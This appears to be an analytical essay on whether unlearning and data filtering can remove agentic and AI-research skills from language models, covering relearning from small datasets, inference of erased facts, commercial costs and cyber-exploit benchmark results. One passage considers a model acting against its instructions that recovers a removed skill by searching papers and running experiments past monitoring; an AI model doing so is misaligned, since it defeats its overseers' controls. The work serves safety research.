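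Removal may also work better in larger models. In the Spanish experiment, the share of unlabelled information that leaked into other weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues find this encouraging but call their work a proof of concept. Children's stories in another language are also unusually easy to isolate, because the two languages share few words. The same trend might not hold for a skill that appears in the same sentences as the abilities the developer wants to keep.

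### What labels would isolate planning or research?

No published experiment appears to have tried to remove a language model's ability to plan over long horizons or do machine learning research. Some recent work that sounds similar has different targets. "Agentic unlearning", a method introduced in February 2026, deletes information from an agent's memory and weights but does not try to remove its ability to act as an agent. *OBLIVION* (2026) studies the withdrawal of an operational skill, which is a set of instructions and programs installed for an agent. It tests whether the agent can rebuild the skill from leftover helper programs, notes in its memory and records of earlier tasks.

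The closest precedent is a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which an agent learned by reinforcement to reach two kinds of target, a diamond and a ghost, on a grid of 25 squares. Localisation stored the two behaviours in separate modules, so the researchers could use the diamond module alone. This worked to some extent even when they could see which target the agent had reached in only 1% of cases. But the label was obvious whenever they could see the target, and the two behaviours were alternatives, whereas an agent plans and writes code in the same project.

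Cloud and colleagues call the choice of data for localising broad capabilities an open problem. To remove planning, a developer might start by labelling records of long agent sessions as the target. But a session of 300 actions consists mostly of reading files, editing code and running tests. With selective gradient masking, the rest of the network would learn those skills from safe text. Deletion would then remove only what the long sessions had added, which might be very little if the model can learn to track a goal from shorter tasks.

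Absorption could cause the opposite problem. The reserved weights might become good at recovering from errors and supply that skill on unlabelled text too, so the other weights would learn less of it. Deleting the reserved weights would then also weaken the model on short tasks. Absorption is useful for biology because the developer wants everything about the subject in one place, but with a shared skill it could remove an ability that customers need.

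Matched examples might work better. A developer could collect four-hour software projects, divide each into short jobs, and label the complete projects as the target and the short jobs as safe. The two sets would differ mainly in the coordination of many steps. A finer approach would label the moments when an agent remembers an early constraint or abandons a failing plan. But similar moments occur in ten-minute repairs, where they would need to be labeled safe, so a classifier would have to tell them apart from context.

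Machine learning research is easier to label, because papers, training programs and experiment logs contain distinctive terms. The safe text could include ordinary software, statistics and reports of experiments in other sciences. The reserved weights would probably store the names of libraries, standard recipes and published findings, which manuals and papers can restore. They might also store research judgement, if the model learned it mainly from the labelled text.

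Researchers could test this by deleting the reserved weights and giving the model those manuals and papers. If the model still failed at research but performed as well as before on other software work, that would be evidence against both the second and third premises.

The main obstacle is cost, because localising what a model learns in pretraining requires training it from scratch, and the model must be large enough to do some research. Adapters on a finished model would be much cheaper, but deleting them cannot remove what the frozen weights already contain. A developer could still use adapters to test how much agentic skill comes from post-training, and whether that part can be deleted without making the model worse at short tasks.

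## Whether a removed skill would stay removed

If a developer managed to delete a model's skill at machine learning research but keep its ability to do ordinary software work, the risk would be lower only while the skill stayed deleted. If the third premise is right, that would not be long, because whatever is specific to research is small, public and easy to restore.

A deleted skill can return in three ways. Someone can supply the missing information, in the prompt or through a search tool, or train the model further. The model can also infer the missing information from what it still knows. Supplying documents takes a little effort in every session, while retraining takes more but only has to succeed once.

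### Supplying the missing information

In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue that even after perfect unlearning, a user can reintroduce the removed knowledge in a prompt. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer then erases all knowledge of tigers. If a user writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to erase "big" or "striped", which would damage what the model knows about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They support their argument with examples like this one rather than experiments.

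For machine learning engineering, the missing definition might be a chapter of a software library's manual. Pasting in a 50,000-token chapter adds 15 cents to a session if the model's owner charges $3 per million tokens.

Documents help only if the model still has the abilities it needs to use them. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, so that it would know nothing about digital computers. They then gave models of this kind example Python functions and 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that shifts letters five places forward, for instance, one model wrote the reverse by changing a plus to a minus. Models with the same design trained on the modern web did far better.

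A few examples in the prompt could not make up for a complete lack of programming knowledge. But if a developer removed a model's research skill and kept its ordinary programming skill, the model would still have the knowledge it needs to use a manual.

### Training the model further

Retraining took the pre-1931 model further. *talkie-1930-coder* is that model after training on 100,000 recorded sessions of a coding agent. It was tested on most of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from public Python projects, where a repair counts if the project's tests then pass. It fixed 4.48% of 446 bugs, or 20 on average. The web-trained twin fixed 5.75%, or about 26, after similar training, according to Featherless AI's *talkie-web-coder*. Having read code in pretraining thus led to only about six more fixes. However, both scores are so low that the test may have hidden a larger difference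 in ability, and 100,000 sessions is a lot of training.

Much smaller training sets can have a large effect on a model that already programs well. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 demonstrations of software development and research work. Four doctoral students produced the demonstrations by working on each task with GPT-5 until they succeeded. The training raised GLM-4.5's average score from 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench, a benchmark of ten long tasks such as building a chat program or comparing language models on a dataset. Training it instead on 10,000 demonstrations from another collection raised the score only to 47.8%.

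The 78 demonstrations average 42,400 tokens each, or about 3.3 million in total. O'Brien and colleagues used about 90 times as many to try to teach their filtered models dangerous biology, and the models still largely resisted. But GLM-4.5's makers had trained it to write code and call tools and had removed nothing, so the demonstrations probably taught it to apply skills it already had. The result shows how little data a capable model needs to learn to act as an agent. A model might need far more training to relearn a removed skill.

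The improvement was also narrow. Xiao and colleagues tested the model on other coding, science and tool-use benchmarks without the command-line program it had used in training, and its average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%. Their example query, a request to build a Gomoku game, is also one of the ten AgencyBench tasks, so that benchmark may be unusually close to the model's training data.

Newer experiments with small training sets found smaller gains. The CodeArts Model Team's *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) used 752 demonstrations of Python repairs and trained only on the parts that contained useful decisions. On SWE-bench Verified, a model with 30 billion parameters improved from 26.6% to 43.4%, and one with 106 billion improved from 42.2% to 48.4%. Two models with more than 200 billion parameters gained about 2 points each, perhaps because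 they were already close to the test's maximum score. The team says the method works when a model already understands code and tools.

The team's experiment with ArkTS, a Huawei programming language with little public text about it, comes closest to restoring missing knowledge. After training on fewer than 1,000 demonstrations, GLM-4.7 produced apps that compiled 61.3% of the time, up from 42.8%. Most of its earlier failures came from breaking rules that distinguish ArkTS from the similar language TypeScript, and after training it broke one of the main rules much less often. The third premise predicts this result, since the model already had the general skill and lacked only a little specific knowledge.

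Other small training sets have worked on smaller models. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter agent that learned from 704 demonstrations. Only one agent of its size scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, and that agent learned from 3,321. In *C-World* (2026), models trained on 1,170 examples called tools better than models trained on about a hundred times as many, though the best still scored only 30%.

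Demonstrations of agents at work may not be enough on their own to restore a removed skill. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that training on agent data alone made a model a worse agent, and that mixing in general instruction data gave much better results. This supports the second premise, that agentic capability depends on general competences. But an attacker could easily find general instruction data, and a reduced model that was still useful to customers would have kept most of those competences anyway.

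Nobody appears to have removed agentic skill from a model and then counted how many demonstrations it takes to restore it. A deliberately removed skill might be harder to teach than one the model never learned. Sondej and colleagues' small models, for instance, were still bad at Python after brief retraining.

### How much training material exists

Material for retraining a coding agent is plentiful because a computer can check whether a code repair works. *Scaling Data for Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a method that automatically generated 50,000 tasks from the code of 128 public projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 20,000 of them, and the researchers collected 5,016 of its sessions. Training on those sessions raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* contains 258,134 sessions, of which 155,144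 were successful.

Machine learning papers are mostly free to read, and many come with code. Expert material on weapons is much harder to assemble, as the cost of WMDP's stand-in questions and datasets suggests, and nobody can generate more of it by running a program and checking the result.

There is less material for teaching long or open-ended work. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) notes that demonstrations by human experts are expensive to collect and that agents fail at most software tasks, so many tasks have no usable demonstration. Most existing collections consist of short tasks, according to *MindForge* (2026), which used GLM-5.2 to produce sessions that average 182 turns. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026) adds that open research still struggles to find out how developers train agents that are good at many kinds of work. Research judgement would be even harder to teach this way, because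 no automatic test can measure whether a question was worth asking.

Many of these collections also depend on a capable model to produce the demonstrations. If every developer removed agentic skill, new collections would become harder to make. But if only one developer removed it, the supply would change little, and anyone can already download some collections.

### Working it out from what is left

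A model may also recover erased knowledge by inferring it from what it still knows. Suppose that C follows from A and B. A developer who wants to erase C for good has three options. The developer could erase A or B as well, but that removes more than intended. The developer could weaken the model's reasoning in general, but that ruins the model. Or the developer could try to stop the model from combining A and B while leaving it able to combine everything else. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules more readily than rules with arbitrary exceptions, so such a block might be easy to get around.

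In machine learning, C could be the rule that when the training error suddenly grows, smaller updates may help. Suppose a model has lost this rule but still knows calculus and the basic idea of training. It can consider the simplest possible case, in which the error is ½aw², where w is a single weight and a measures how sharply the error curve bends. The slope at w is aw. If η is the size of the update, training changes the weight to

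w′ = w − ηaw = (1 − ηa)w

With a = 10 and η = 0.3, each update multiplies the weight by −2, so the error quadruples. With η = 0.05, each update halves the weight, and the error falls to a quarter. In general, the error shrinks only if η is less than 2/a.

A real network has billions of weights, and its error can jump for other reasons, so the model would have to treat the rule as a hypothesis. But it could test this in minutes by running the training program with smaller updates. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove the model's knowledge of elementary calculus and the basic idea of training, as well as its ability to try something and read the result.

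The H5N1 mutations in WMDP-Bio's sample question are different, because general virology leaves many possible combinations and only an experiment shows which ones appear as the virus spreads through the air. A model that has never read the result cannot work it out by reasoning better. But Shumailov and colleagues point out that a model with enough general chemistry may be able to work out how to make an explosive.

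Models can also draw conclusions from hints scattered across their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from an unnamed "City 50337" to known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its food, without writing out any reasoning. It was unreliable, and in a similar experiment it failed to learn some simple mathematical functions. GPT-4 did better, though it too is now an old model.

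*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six kinds of reasoning that can bring back an erased fact, including chains of other facts, aliases and the elimination of alternatives. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tries to block such reasoning. For example, erasing the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings also requires dealing with what the model has learned about their parents. The method searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target fact and discards any that do not imply it. Among the sets of facts whose removal would break every remaining chain, it then picks the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

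For example, suppose the model assigns 90% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father and 60% to him being Ginny's, and 80% and 70% to Molly being their mother. Each parent provides one chain. Removing the weaker link in each breaks both chains while removing the smallest total confidence, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The model then retains who Ron's parents are but not who Ginny's are.

Wang and colleagues tried to erase 100 facts from the Harry Potter books in each of two models. Their forgetting score is 1 when every supporting chain is broken. The table gives the results for gradient ascent, one of the five unlearning methods they tested.

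| What they erased | Gemma 4: forgetting | Gemma 4: reasoning test | Qwen3.5: forgetting | Qwen3.5: reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The target facts only | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| The targets and the cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Erasing everything that supported the targets destroyed Gemma's ability to reason, while making only the smallest cut avoided most of the damage. In Qwen, the cut broke nearly all the supporting chains but changed the model's answers to about a quarter of questions about neighbouring facts. *GONE* (2026) also reports lower accuracy on neighbouring facts that were closely entangled with the target. As the number of targets in Qwen rose from 50 to 200, the average forgetting score across all five methods fell from 0.99 to 0.73.

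Developers can therefore block inference to a limited set of facts with moderate drawbacks, but blocking inference to a skill would be much harder. Every way of working out the rule about smaller updates uses calculus, programming or experiment, and ordinary users need all three. The method also breaks only chains of facts stored inside the model, so it cannot stop a model from running an experiment and learning the answer from the result.

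*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a direct test of whether a model can rederive an erased result. Researchers would erase the result and everything that leads to it, give the model some basic tools, and use a proof checker or hidden tests to see whether it finds the result again. A developer could run the same test on a published training technique.

### Whom removal would stop

How much an incomplete removal helps depends on who wants the skill back, and on whether they can simply use another model.

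| Who wants the skill | Can they supply information? | Can they retrain the model? | Can they use another model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside user without the weights | Yes, unless a filter stops them | Only if the company offers fine-tuning | Yes, if a comparable one is available |
| A rival developer | No need | No need | Yes, its own |
| Someone with open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a comparable one is available |
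| The developer | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it keeps a complete version |
| A model acting against its instructions | Yes, if it can search or run programs | Only with access to its weights and enough chips | Only if it can reach one |

Removal is most useful against an outside user, because a jailbreak cannot restore missing knowledge. The user could still paste in manuals and papers, so the developer would need filters as well. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But automating AI research at scale takes far more computing power than most outside users have.

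Removing the skill from one developer's model would barely affect a rival developer with its own models. It could slow a rival that trains its models on that model's answers, since those answers would no longer demonstrate the skill.

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to restore a removed skill, so removal only makes the skill harder to get. Restoring it takes little effort when the data is public, as it was for the viral proteins Maiwald and colleagues studied and is for programming. If the first person to restore the skill shares the result, nobody else has to repeat the work. Unpublished knowledge about very large training runs could be much harder to replace.

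A delay can still be valuable. If a company releases a model without the skill in January and outsiders need until April to restore it, other people have three months to prepare. The delay doesn't help if a comparable open-weight model already has the skill.

Removal does not restrain a developer that keeps a complete version. It could still limit most of the staff if only a few have access to that version, and it would limit a thief who steals only the reduced one.

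A model acting against its instructions is the hardest case to judge. It may be unable to retrain itself, so it would have to make up for the missing skill by searching for papers and running trial experiments, which would slow it down and leave traces that a monitoring system could notice. This protection works best for a model with no ordinary reason to train other models, such as one that answers customers' billing questions. In a model that does research for the developer, the same activity would look like normal work.

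## What removal would cost in usefulness

Removal works best against outside users, nearly all of whom are customers with ordinary work to do. The fourth premise is that removing enough capability to lower the risk would also ruin the model for them. Nobody appears to have tested this on a model good enough to do research. The nearest measurements come from training models on data with and without computer code, which both agentic work and machine learning engineering rely on.

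### Models trained without code

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models with 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one test, they trained six of the smaller models on 200 billion tokens each, with the share of code ranging from 0% to 100%. The model trained without code scored zero on programming. Compared with that model, the one trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on reasoning in ordinary language and 3.4% lower on world knowledge. These percentages are relative, so a 3.4% gain would lift a score of 50 to 51.7. At 75% code, the loss in world knowledge grew to 31%.

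The timing of the code mattered too. Models that began with an even mix of code and text and finished mostly on text beat the text-only model by 8.2% on reasoning and about 4% on world knowledge. Developers often end pretraining with a short phase on their best data. This phase raised reasoning scores by 3.6% when a fifth of the data was code, but did not raise them when the data had no code.

Code might help other abilities, or it might only crowd out useful text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the two effects with models of 374 million parameters. In one design, code replaced text and the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In the other, they kept all the text and put code on top, so that

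total tokens = text tokens / (1 − m)

where m is the share of code. A model with half code therefore saw 264 billion tokens.

In both designs, more code improved performance on arithmetic and on translating sentences into logical formulas, but worsened it on general knowledge and some purely linguistic tasks, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. On a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, replacing text with code made the effects more uneven and significantly strengthened the largest gains, but the average change was not significant.

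The models in these experiments were too small to work as agents, and developers have since trained far larger ones on far more text. Within these limits, the results are evidence against the fourth premise for anyone who doesn't need programming, because leaving out all the code changed most other scores by only a few percent.

In a larger experiment, reported in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and trained models with and without its standalone programs. Removing the programs made the models much worse at programming, as expected, but better at mathematics. The model trained with the programs scored 14% lower on average across the mathematics tests and 47% lower on a set of olympiad problems, but there was hardly any difference on easy word problems.

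The fixed budget partly explains the gain, because Zhao and colleagues replaced the programs with more of everything else, including mathematics. If code had taken up a fifth of the corpus, this would have added 25% more mathematics text. A developer who cut code could make the same substitution, so the gain is real, but it does not show that code harms reasoning.

The experiment also kept material that mixes code with prose, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Zhao and colleagues think this material accounts for much of the benefit that earlier studies credited to code. Aryabumi and colleagues had removed GitHub and Stack Exchange from their text, so their text-only models were trained without many such pages as well as without the programs. A developer who wanted a model that could not program would have to delete the mixed material too, because worked examples with explanations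 teach programming, and the loss in reasoning would then probably return.

Other text might make up for some of the loss. Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise the structure of code, then used it to find mathematics text with a similar step-by-step layout. When they replaced part of their ordinary mathematics text with this text, mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average and programming scores fell by only about 1%. They did not try this in a model trained without code.

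Tool use could suffer even in products that never write a program, such as an airline's booking assistant that calls a tool to change a seat. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) points out that a tool call consists largely of braces, colons and quotation marks, which are common in code and rare in prose. A small model trained mostly on prose therefore assigns a low probability to each of these symbols. But a small amount of further training might fix this. Petty and colleagues found that including code in pretraining made almost no difference to whether their fine-tuned models closed their brackets.

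### What practice at coding teaches

A developer could leave code in the pretraining data and drop the later stage in which a model practises programming by reinforcement learning. This would do little harm to the model's other abilities if the practice taught only programming, but the evidence on that is mixed.

*SWE-RL* (2025) describes a stage of training in which a 70-billion-parameter model was trained only on repairing software. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 63.2% to 73.7% when answers had to be in a fixed format, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% under more lenient marking. Most of the gain therefore came from following the format instructions, which is useful to customers, rather than from better mathematics.

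In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on code improved a model already tuned to follow instructions on most other tests, but affected the untuned version differently. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained small models to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics helped them pick better code, but training on code helped little with mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training in other subjects improved results in mathematics, code and science, but helped little with logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables. Skipping the coding stage would probably make a model less useful outside programming, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

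Two studies from Surge AI, which built the training tasks for both, tested agents on long jobs. One of them, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other office tools, none of which was a software engineering task. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, still rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It ran a formal test in 37.5% of its attempts before training and 73.3% afterwards, and the average amount of code it added fell from 416 lines to 112.

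Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, examined what a much larger model learned from 1,700 coding tasks. The reward was

R = share of the new requirements met, if everything that worked before still works
R = 0 otherwise

An attempt that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25, and one that met all 12 but broke an existing feature scored 0. After training, the model's scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. One of them tests adding new features to existing programs. Before training, the median failed attempt on that benchmark already passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. Most failures came from losing track of a requirement, testing too narrowly, breaking something or relying on an unchecked assumption. After training, the model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen conclude that it learned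 how to finish work more than it learned anything new about programming.

An accountant closing the books and a researcher running an experiment need the same habits. If office practice improves software repair, a developer who dropped the coding stage but still trained a good office assistant would restore some of the coding skill. Removing that skill would mean giving up the office assistant too, which supports the fourth premise. The evidence is thin, though. The office study was a single training run with no claim of statistical significance, and its tasks included command-line work. All six benchmarks in the coding study also involved software or the command line.

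### Who would notice the loss

The commercial cost of removing these capabilities depends on what a company sells. Anthropic's Economic Index for September 2025 found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in the Claude app and 44% of traffic from businesses that build on the model. In 77% of the business traffic, the customer handed over a task rather than working through it with the model. OpenAI's study of consumer use, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that only 4.2% of messages concerned programming.

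Both counts are more than a year old, and the OpenAI study left out business customers. They also measure use rather than revenue. Programming could account for a larger share of revenue than of conversations, because a coding agent may process hundreds of times as much text as a recipe request. Still, the contrast suggests that one company could lose a third of its use by removing coding ability, while another's consumer product would lose much less.

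The developers of these models are heavy users themselves. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Both figures are self-reported, and neither directly measures time saved, because people still choose what to build and check the result. But a company that removed these capabilities from the models its own staff use would have to find another way to do that work.

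Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that efforts to limit capabilities "can hinder commercial objectives". They give the example of coding, which is valuable to legitimate users but also useful for cyberattacks.

### Three cuts compared

A developer that wants to sell a general model that cannot automate AI research could leave out all code, only the material on machine learning, or only the material on training very large models. In each case, the developer would delete that text before pretraining and leave out practice tasks on the same subject afterwards.

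| What the developer cuts | What customers lose | What research ability remains |
|---|---|---|
| All code, including tutorials and programming forums | Programming, much data analysis and probably some tool use | Discussing papers, proposing ideas and criticising results, while people write and run the experiments |
| Machine learning papers and libraries | Help with building prediction models, and some statistics | Nearly all of it, once someone supplies papers and manuals |
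| Large-scale pretraining, distributed training and accelerator design | Little, except at AI and chip companies | Research on small models, and general engineering |

The table is an estimate, and the evidence behind it is uneven. Aryabumi and colleagues found that removing all code led to a loss of programming ability and small changes elsewhere, but they tested only small models. The commercial loss is an inference from the usage counts. A company like Anthropic would risk losing more than a third of the conversations in its app and a larger share of its business traffic.

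Code is also hard to remove completely. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from bits of it in English documents. A filter for programs would similarly miss a formula in a gardening blog or a few commands in a complaint about a printer. These fragments would not make a model a good programmer, but it could build on them when a user pasted in a manual. Even so, removing code is the only one of the three cuts that would clearly stop a model from doing research unaided, since it could no longer write and run its own experiments. This is what the fourth premise predicts for a company that sells coding agents.

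Nobody has measured the effect of cutting machine learning papers and libraries from training data. The nearest comparison is Rathi and Radford's removal of medicine, which did little harm outside biology. Machine learning probably overlaps more with neighbouring fields. For example, engineers and weather scientists, as well as machine learning researchers, use NumPy, a Python library for calculating with large tables of numbers. Deleting every program that uses NumPy would make the model less useful to those engineers and scientists. If the developer keeps these programs, the model learns a style of programming that the main machine learning libraries imitate.

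Most customers would hardly notice if only machine learning engineering knowledge were removed. A shop owner could still get a website repaired, but a bank that wanted a model to detect fraud would get worse advice. Because the removal would leave the AI's general skills intact, it would do little damage to usefulness overall, but it would also do little to lower the risk for long.

Even the narrowest cut can slow research disproportionately, and the effect grows as models automate more of the work. When a model leaves people only 10% of the work, research can go up to ten times as fast. If a cut leaves people with 20% instead, the limit falls to five times. A cut that affected only 2% of the work would lower the limit from ten times to about eight.

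These shares are invented, since nobody has published an estimate of how much frontier research depends on this knowledge. If the share is large, removing the knowledge would be a counterexample to the fourth premise, because it would cause a real delay in research with little harm to customers. But the delay would mainly affect newcomers, and the removal would also do some harm in related fields, because people who run large databases also spread work over many machines.

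Shortening the model's time horizon is no cheaper alternative, because it would also lower success on short tasks.

### Why agents outsell tools

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) explains why a company that gives up agentic capability would expect to lose to one that keeps it. In his sense, a tool only answers questions or makes recommendations and leaves a person to decide and act, while an agent acts on its own.

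His argument has an economic part and a technical part. The economic part is that the person becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a shop receives 500 refund requests a day. If a clerk needs two minutes to read each recommendation and approve the payment, the work takes nearly 17 hours. If an agent pays the clear cases and refers 5% of them to the clerk, the clerk spends 50 minutes. As models get faster, waiting for a person takes up a larger share of the total time, so the agent's advantage grows.

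Agency also produces better answers. A system that can choose which page to open, which calculation to run or which example to learn from often finds out more than one that must answer from what it was given, so anyone who builds a good enough tool has a reason to let it choose its own steps. The gains in the Surge AI studies are consistent with this, though they show only that one kind of agent work helps another.

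The argument that agency improves answers matters more for removal than the economic argument. A company could accept slower service and still hope to compete on quality, but if agency also improves quality, a model without it falls behind even with customers who only want advice.

The essay's argument is about incentives, however, and predicts what companies will build if nothing stops them. Buyers also have reasons to prefer a person in charge. A hospital may want a doctor to sign every prescription, and an insurer may refuse to cover payments that nobody approved. The argument is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with a small refund.

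### Selling less than the whole model

Many products do not need autonomy. A model that explains a phone bill does not have to write software, and OpenAI's figures on consumer use suggest that a company could build a large business on writing, advice and explanation. Narrow models could also be smaller and cheaper to run. The fourth premise is too strong for these products, because their customers do not need the ability that would be removed.

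Companies spread the cost of one general model over all their customers. A separate narrow model needs its own training, testing and updates, and the company would still build the general one for everybody else. Some developers already train skills separately, which could make it easier to leave one out. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a general model that learns from specialist models for coding, search, tool use, mathematics and other work. Leaving out the coding specialist would remove only a small part of the coding skill, because the general model already fixed 67.8% of the bugs in a standard test before it learned from the specialists, and 73.4% afterwards.

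A developer could also sell a reduced version to the public and the full version to vetted users. Localisation would suit this, since one training run yields both versions. The commercial loss would then be limited to sales to customers who could not pass the vetting or found it too much trouble.

Whether vetting people for the full version is tolerable depends on how much the public version lacks. If it lacked all programming skill, the company would have to vet freelance web designers, students and accountants who write spreadsheet macros. Most would have good reasons to want the full version, so the company would have to either keep the checks light or turn away much of its business. If the public version lacked only knowledge of very large training runs, few people would need to apply. Vetting would therefore work best when little is removed, but that is also when it would preserve the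 least usefulness.

A society might also decide that the loss is worth bearing. Let C be the yearly cost of a removal to everyone who would have used the capability, H the harm from the disaster it is meant to prevent, and p the amount by which it lowers the yearly probability of that disaster. Removal is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If removal cost $50 billion a year and the harm came to $100 trillion, removal would pay for itself by lowering the yearly probability of that harm by 0.05 percentage points. These numbers are only illustrative. People disagree enormously about that probability, and money is a poor measure of a disaster that could kill many people.

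A company that removes a capability loses the sales itself, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people, so it may keep a capability that society would be better off without. Commercial cost is therefore a reason to expect developers to keep a capability, but it doesn't prove that they should.

An industry-wide rule requiring removal would weaken the incentive to keep the capability, because companies would not lose customers to rivals covered by the same rule. Customers would still lose the capability's benefits, and companies outside the rule's reach could still offer it. Removal should also be compared with other safeguards rather than with doing nothing. If classifiers and restricted access already prevented most of the harm with less loss of usefulness, p should include only the protection that removal added, such as protection after a theft of the weights.

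## Two restrictions tried on deployed models

Anthropic has tried two easier alternatives to removal on models it sells. It avoided training several Claude models on cybersecurity tasks, and it limited how much Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Neither measure removes an ability that a model already has. But the first gives some idea of how much skill a model acquires at tasks it was not trained on, and the second tests whether a developer can single out and restrict AI research based on what people ask for.

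### Leaving cybersecurity out of training

Hacking, like AI research, depends on programming, but it is easier to measure because an attack either works or fails. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had tried to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7, which means holding them down relative to the model's other abilities. It reportedly also avoided cyber tasks when training the next version, Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 followed in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports on that model's testing, states that the company did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks and that any cyber skill it shows probably comes from general improvement. Anthropic describes the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 in similar terms.

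Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model at the time, after switching off the safeguards on all three. The OSS-Fuzz test consists of about 830 entry points into open-source programs. The model has to find a flaw without hints and turn it into an exploit, code that uses the flaw to take control of the program. Causing a crash earns the lowest score above zero.

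In the Firefox test, the model starts from known crashes in one version of the browser and makes 250 attempts to build a working exploit. ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches on the way to a full exploit. CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack.

The last column of the table gives the share of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 that Opus 5 covered.

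| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench: average milestones | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
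| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Leaving cyber training out of Opus 5 did not stop hacking skill from improving. Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 and twice as often as Opus 4.8. This makes sense if finding a flaw mostly means reading code closely, which a coding agent practises whenever it fixes a bug. General improvement also seems to have raised Opus 5's full exploits on ExploitBench from 2 to 99.

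Opus 5 still lagged in exploitation. In the Firefox test, it made some progress in 218 attempts and completed the exploit in 131 of them (60%), while Mythos 5 completed 221 out of 225 (98%). Yet the two models were about equal in general ability. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on Anthropic's combined index of test scores, a difference well within the margin of error.

This counts against any version of the second premise in which general ability determines everything else. Exploitation seems to depend partly on a specialised skill that models do not fully learn from ordinary software work. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate.

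The gap provides less protection than it seems to if an attacker can retry. At 52% per attempt, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time, about the same as a single attempt by Mythos 5. But an agent's attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so retrying would help less than that.

### Other explanations for the gap

A clean experiment would be to train two copies of Opus 5, one with cyber tasks and one without. Anthropic instead compared different models and has not published their training tasks. Mythos 5's lead may come from deliberate training on hacking, its size or some other difference in training. The comparison also cannot show what data filtering would do, because Opus 5 was trained on public web text, which presumably included many security advisories and descriptions of attacks.

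The exploit counts on OSS-Fuzz are too small to prove much. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in 20. The Firefox figures are much stronger evidence, although Anthropic ran both tests itself and built the OSS-Fuzz one.

Opus 5 may also have a weakness unrelated to hacking. Anthropic twice gave an early version 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30 designs, while the early version of Opus 5 produced 17 in one run and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

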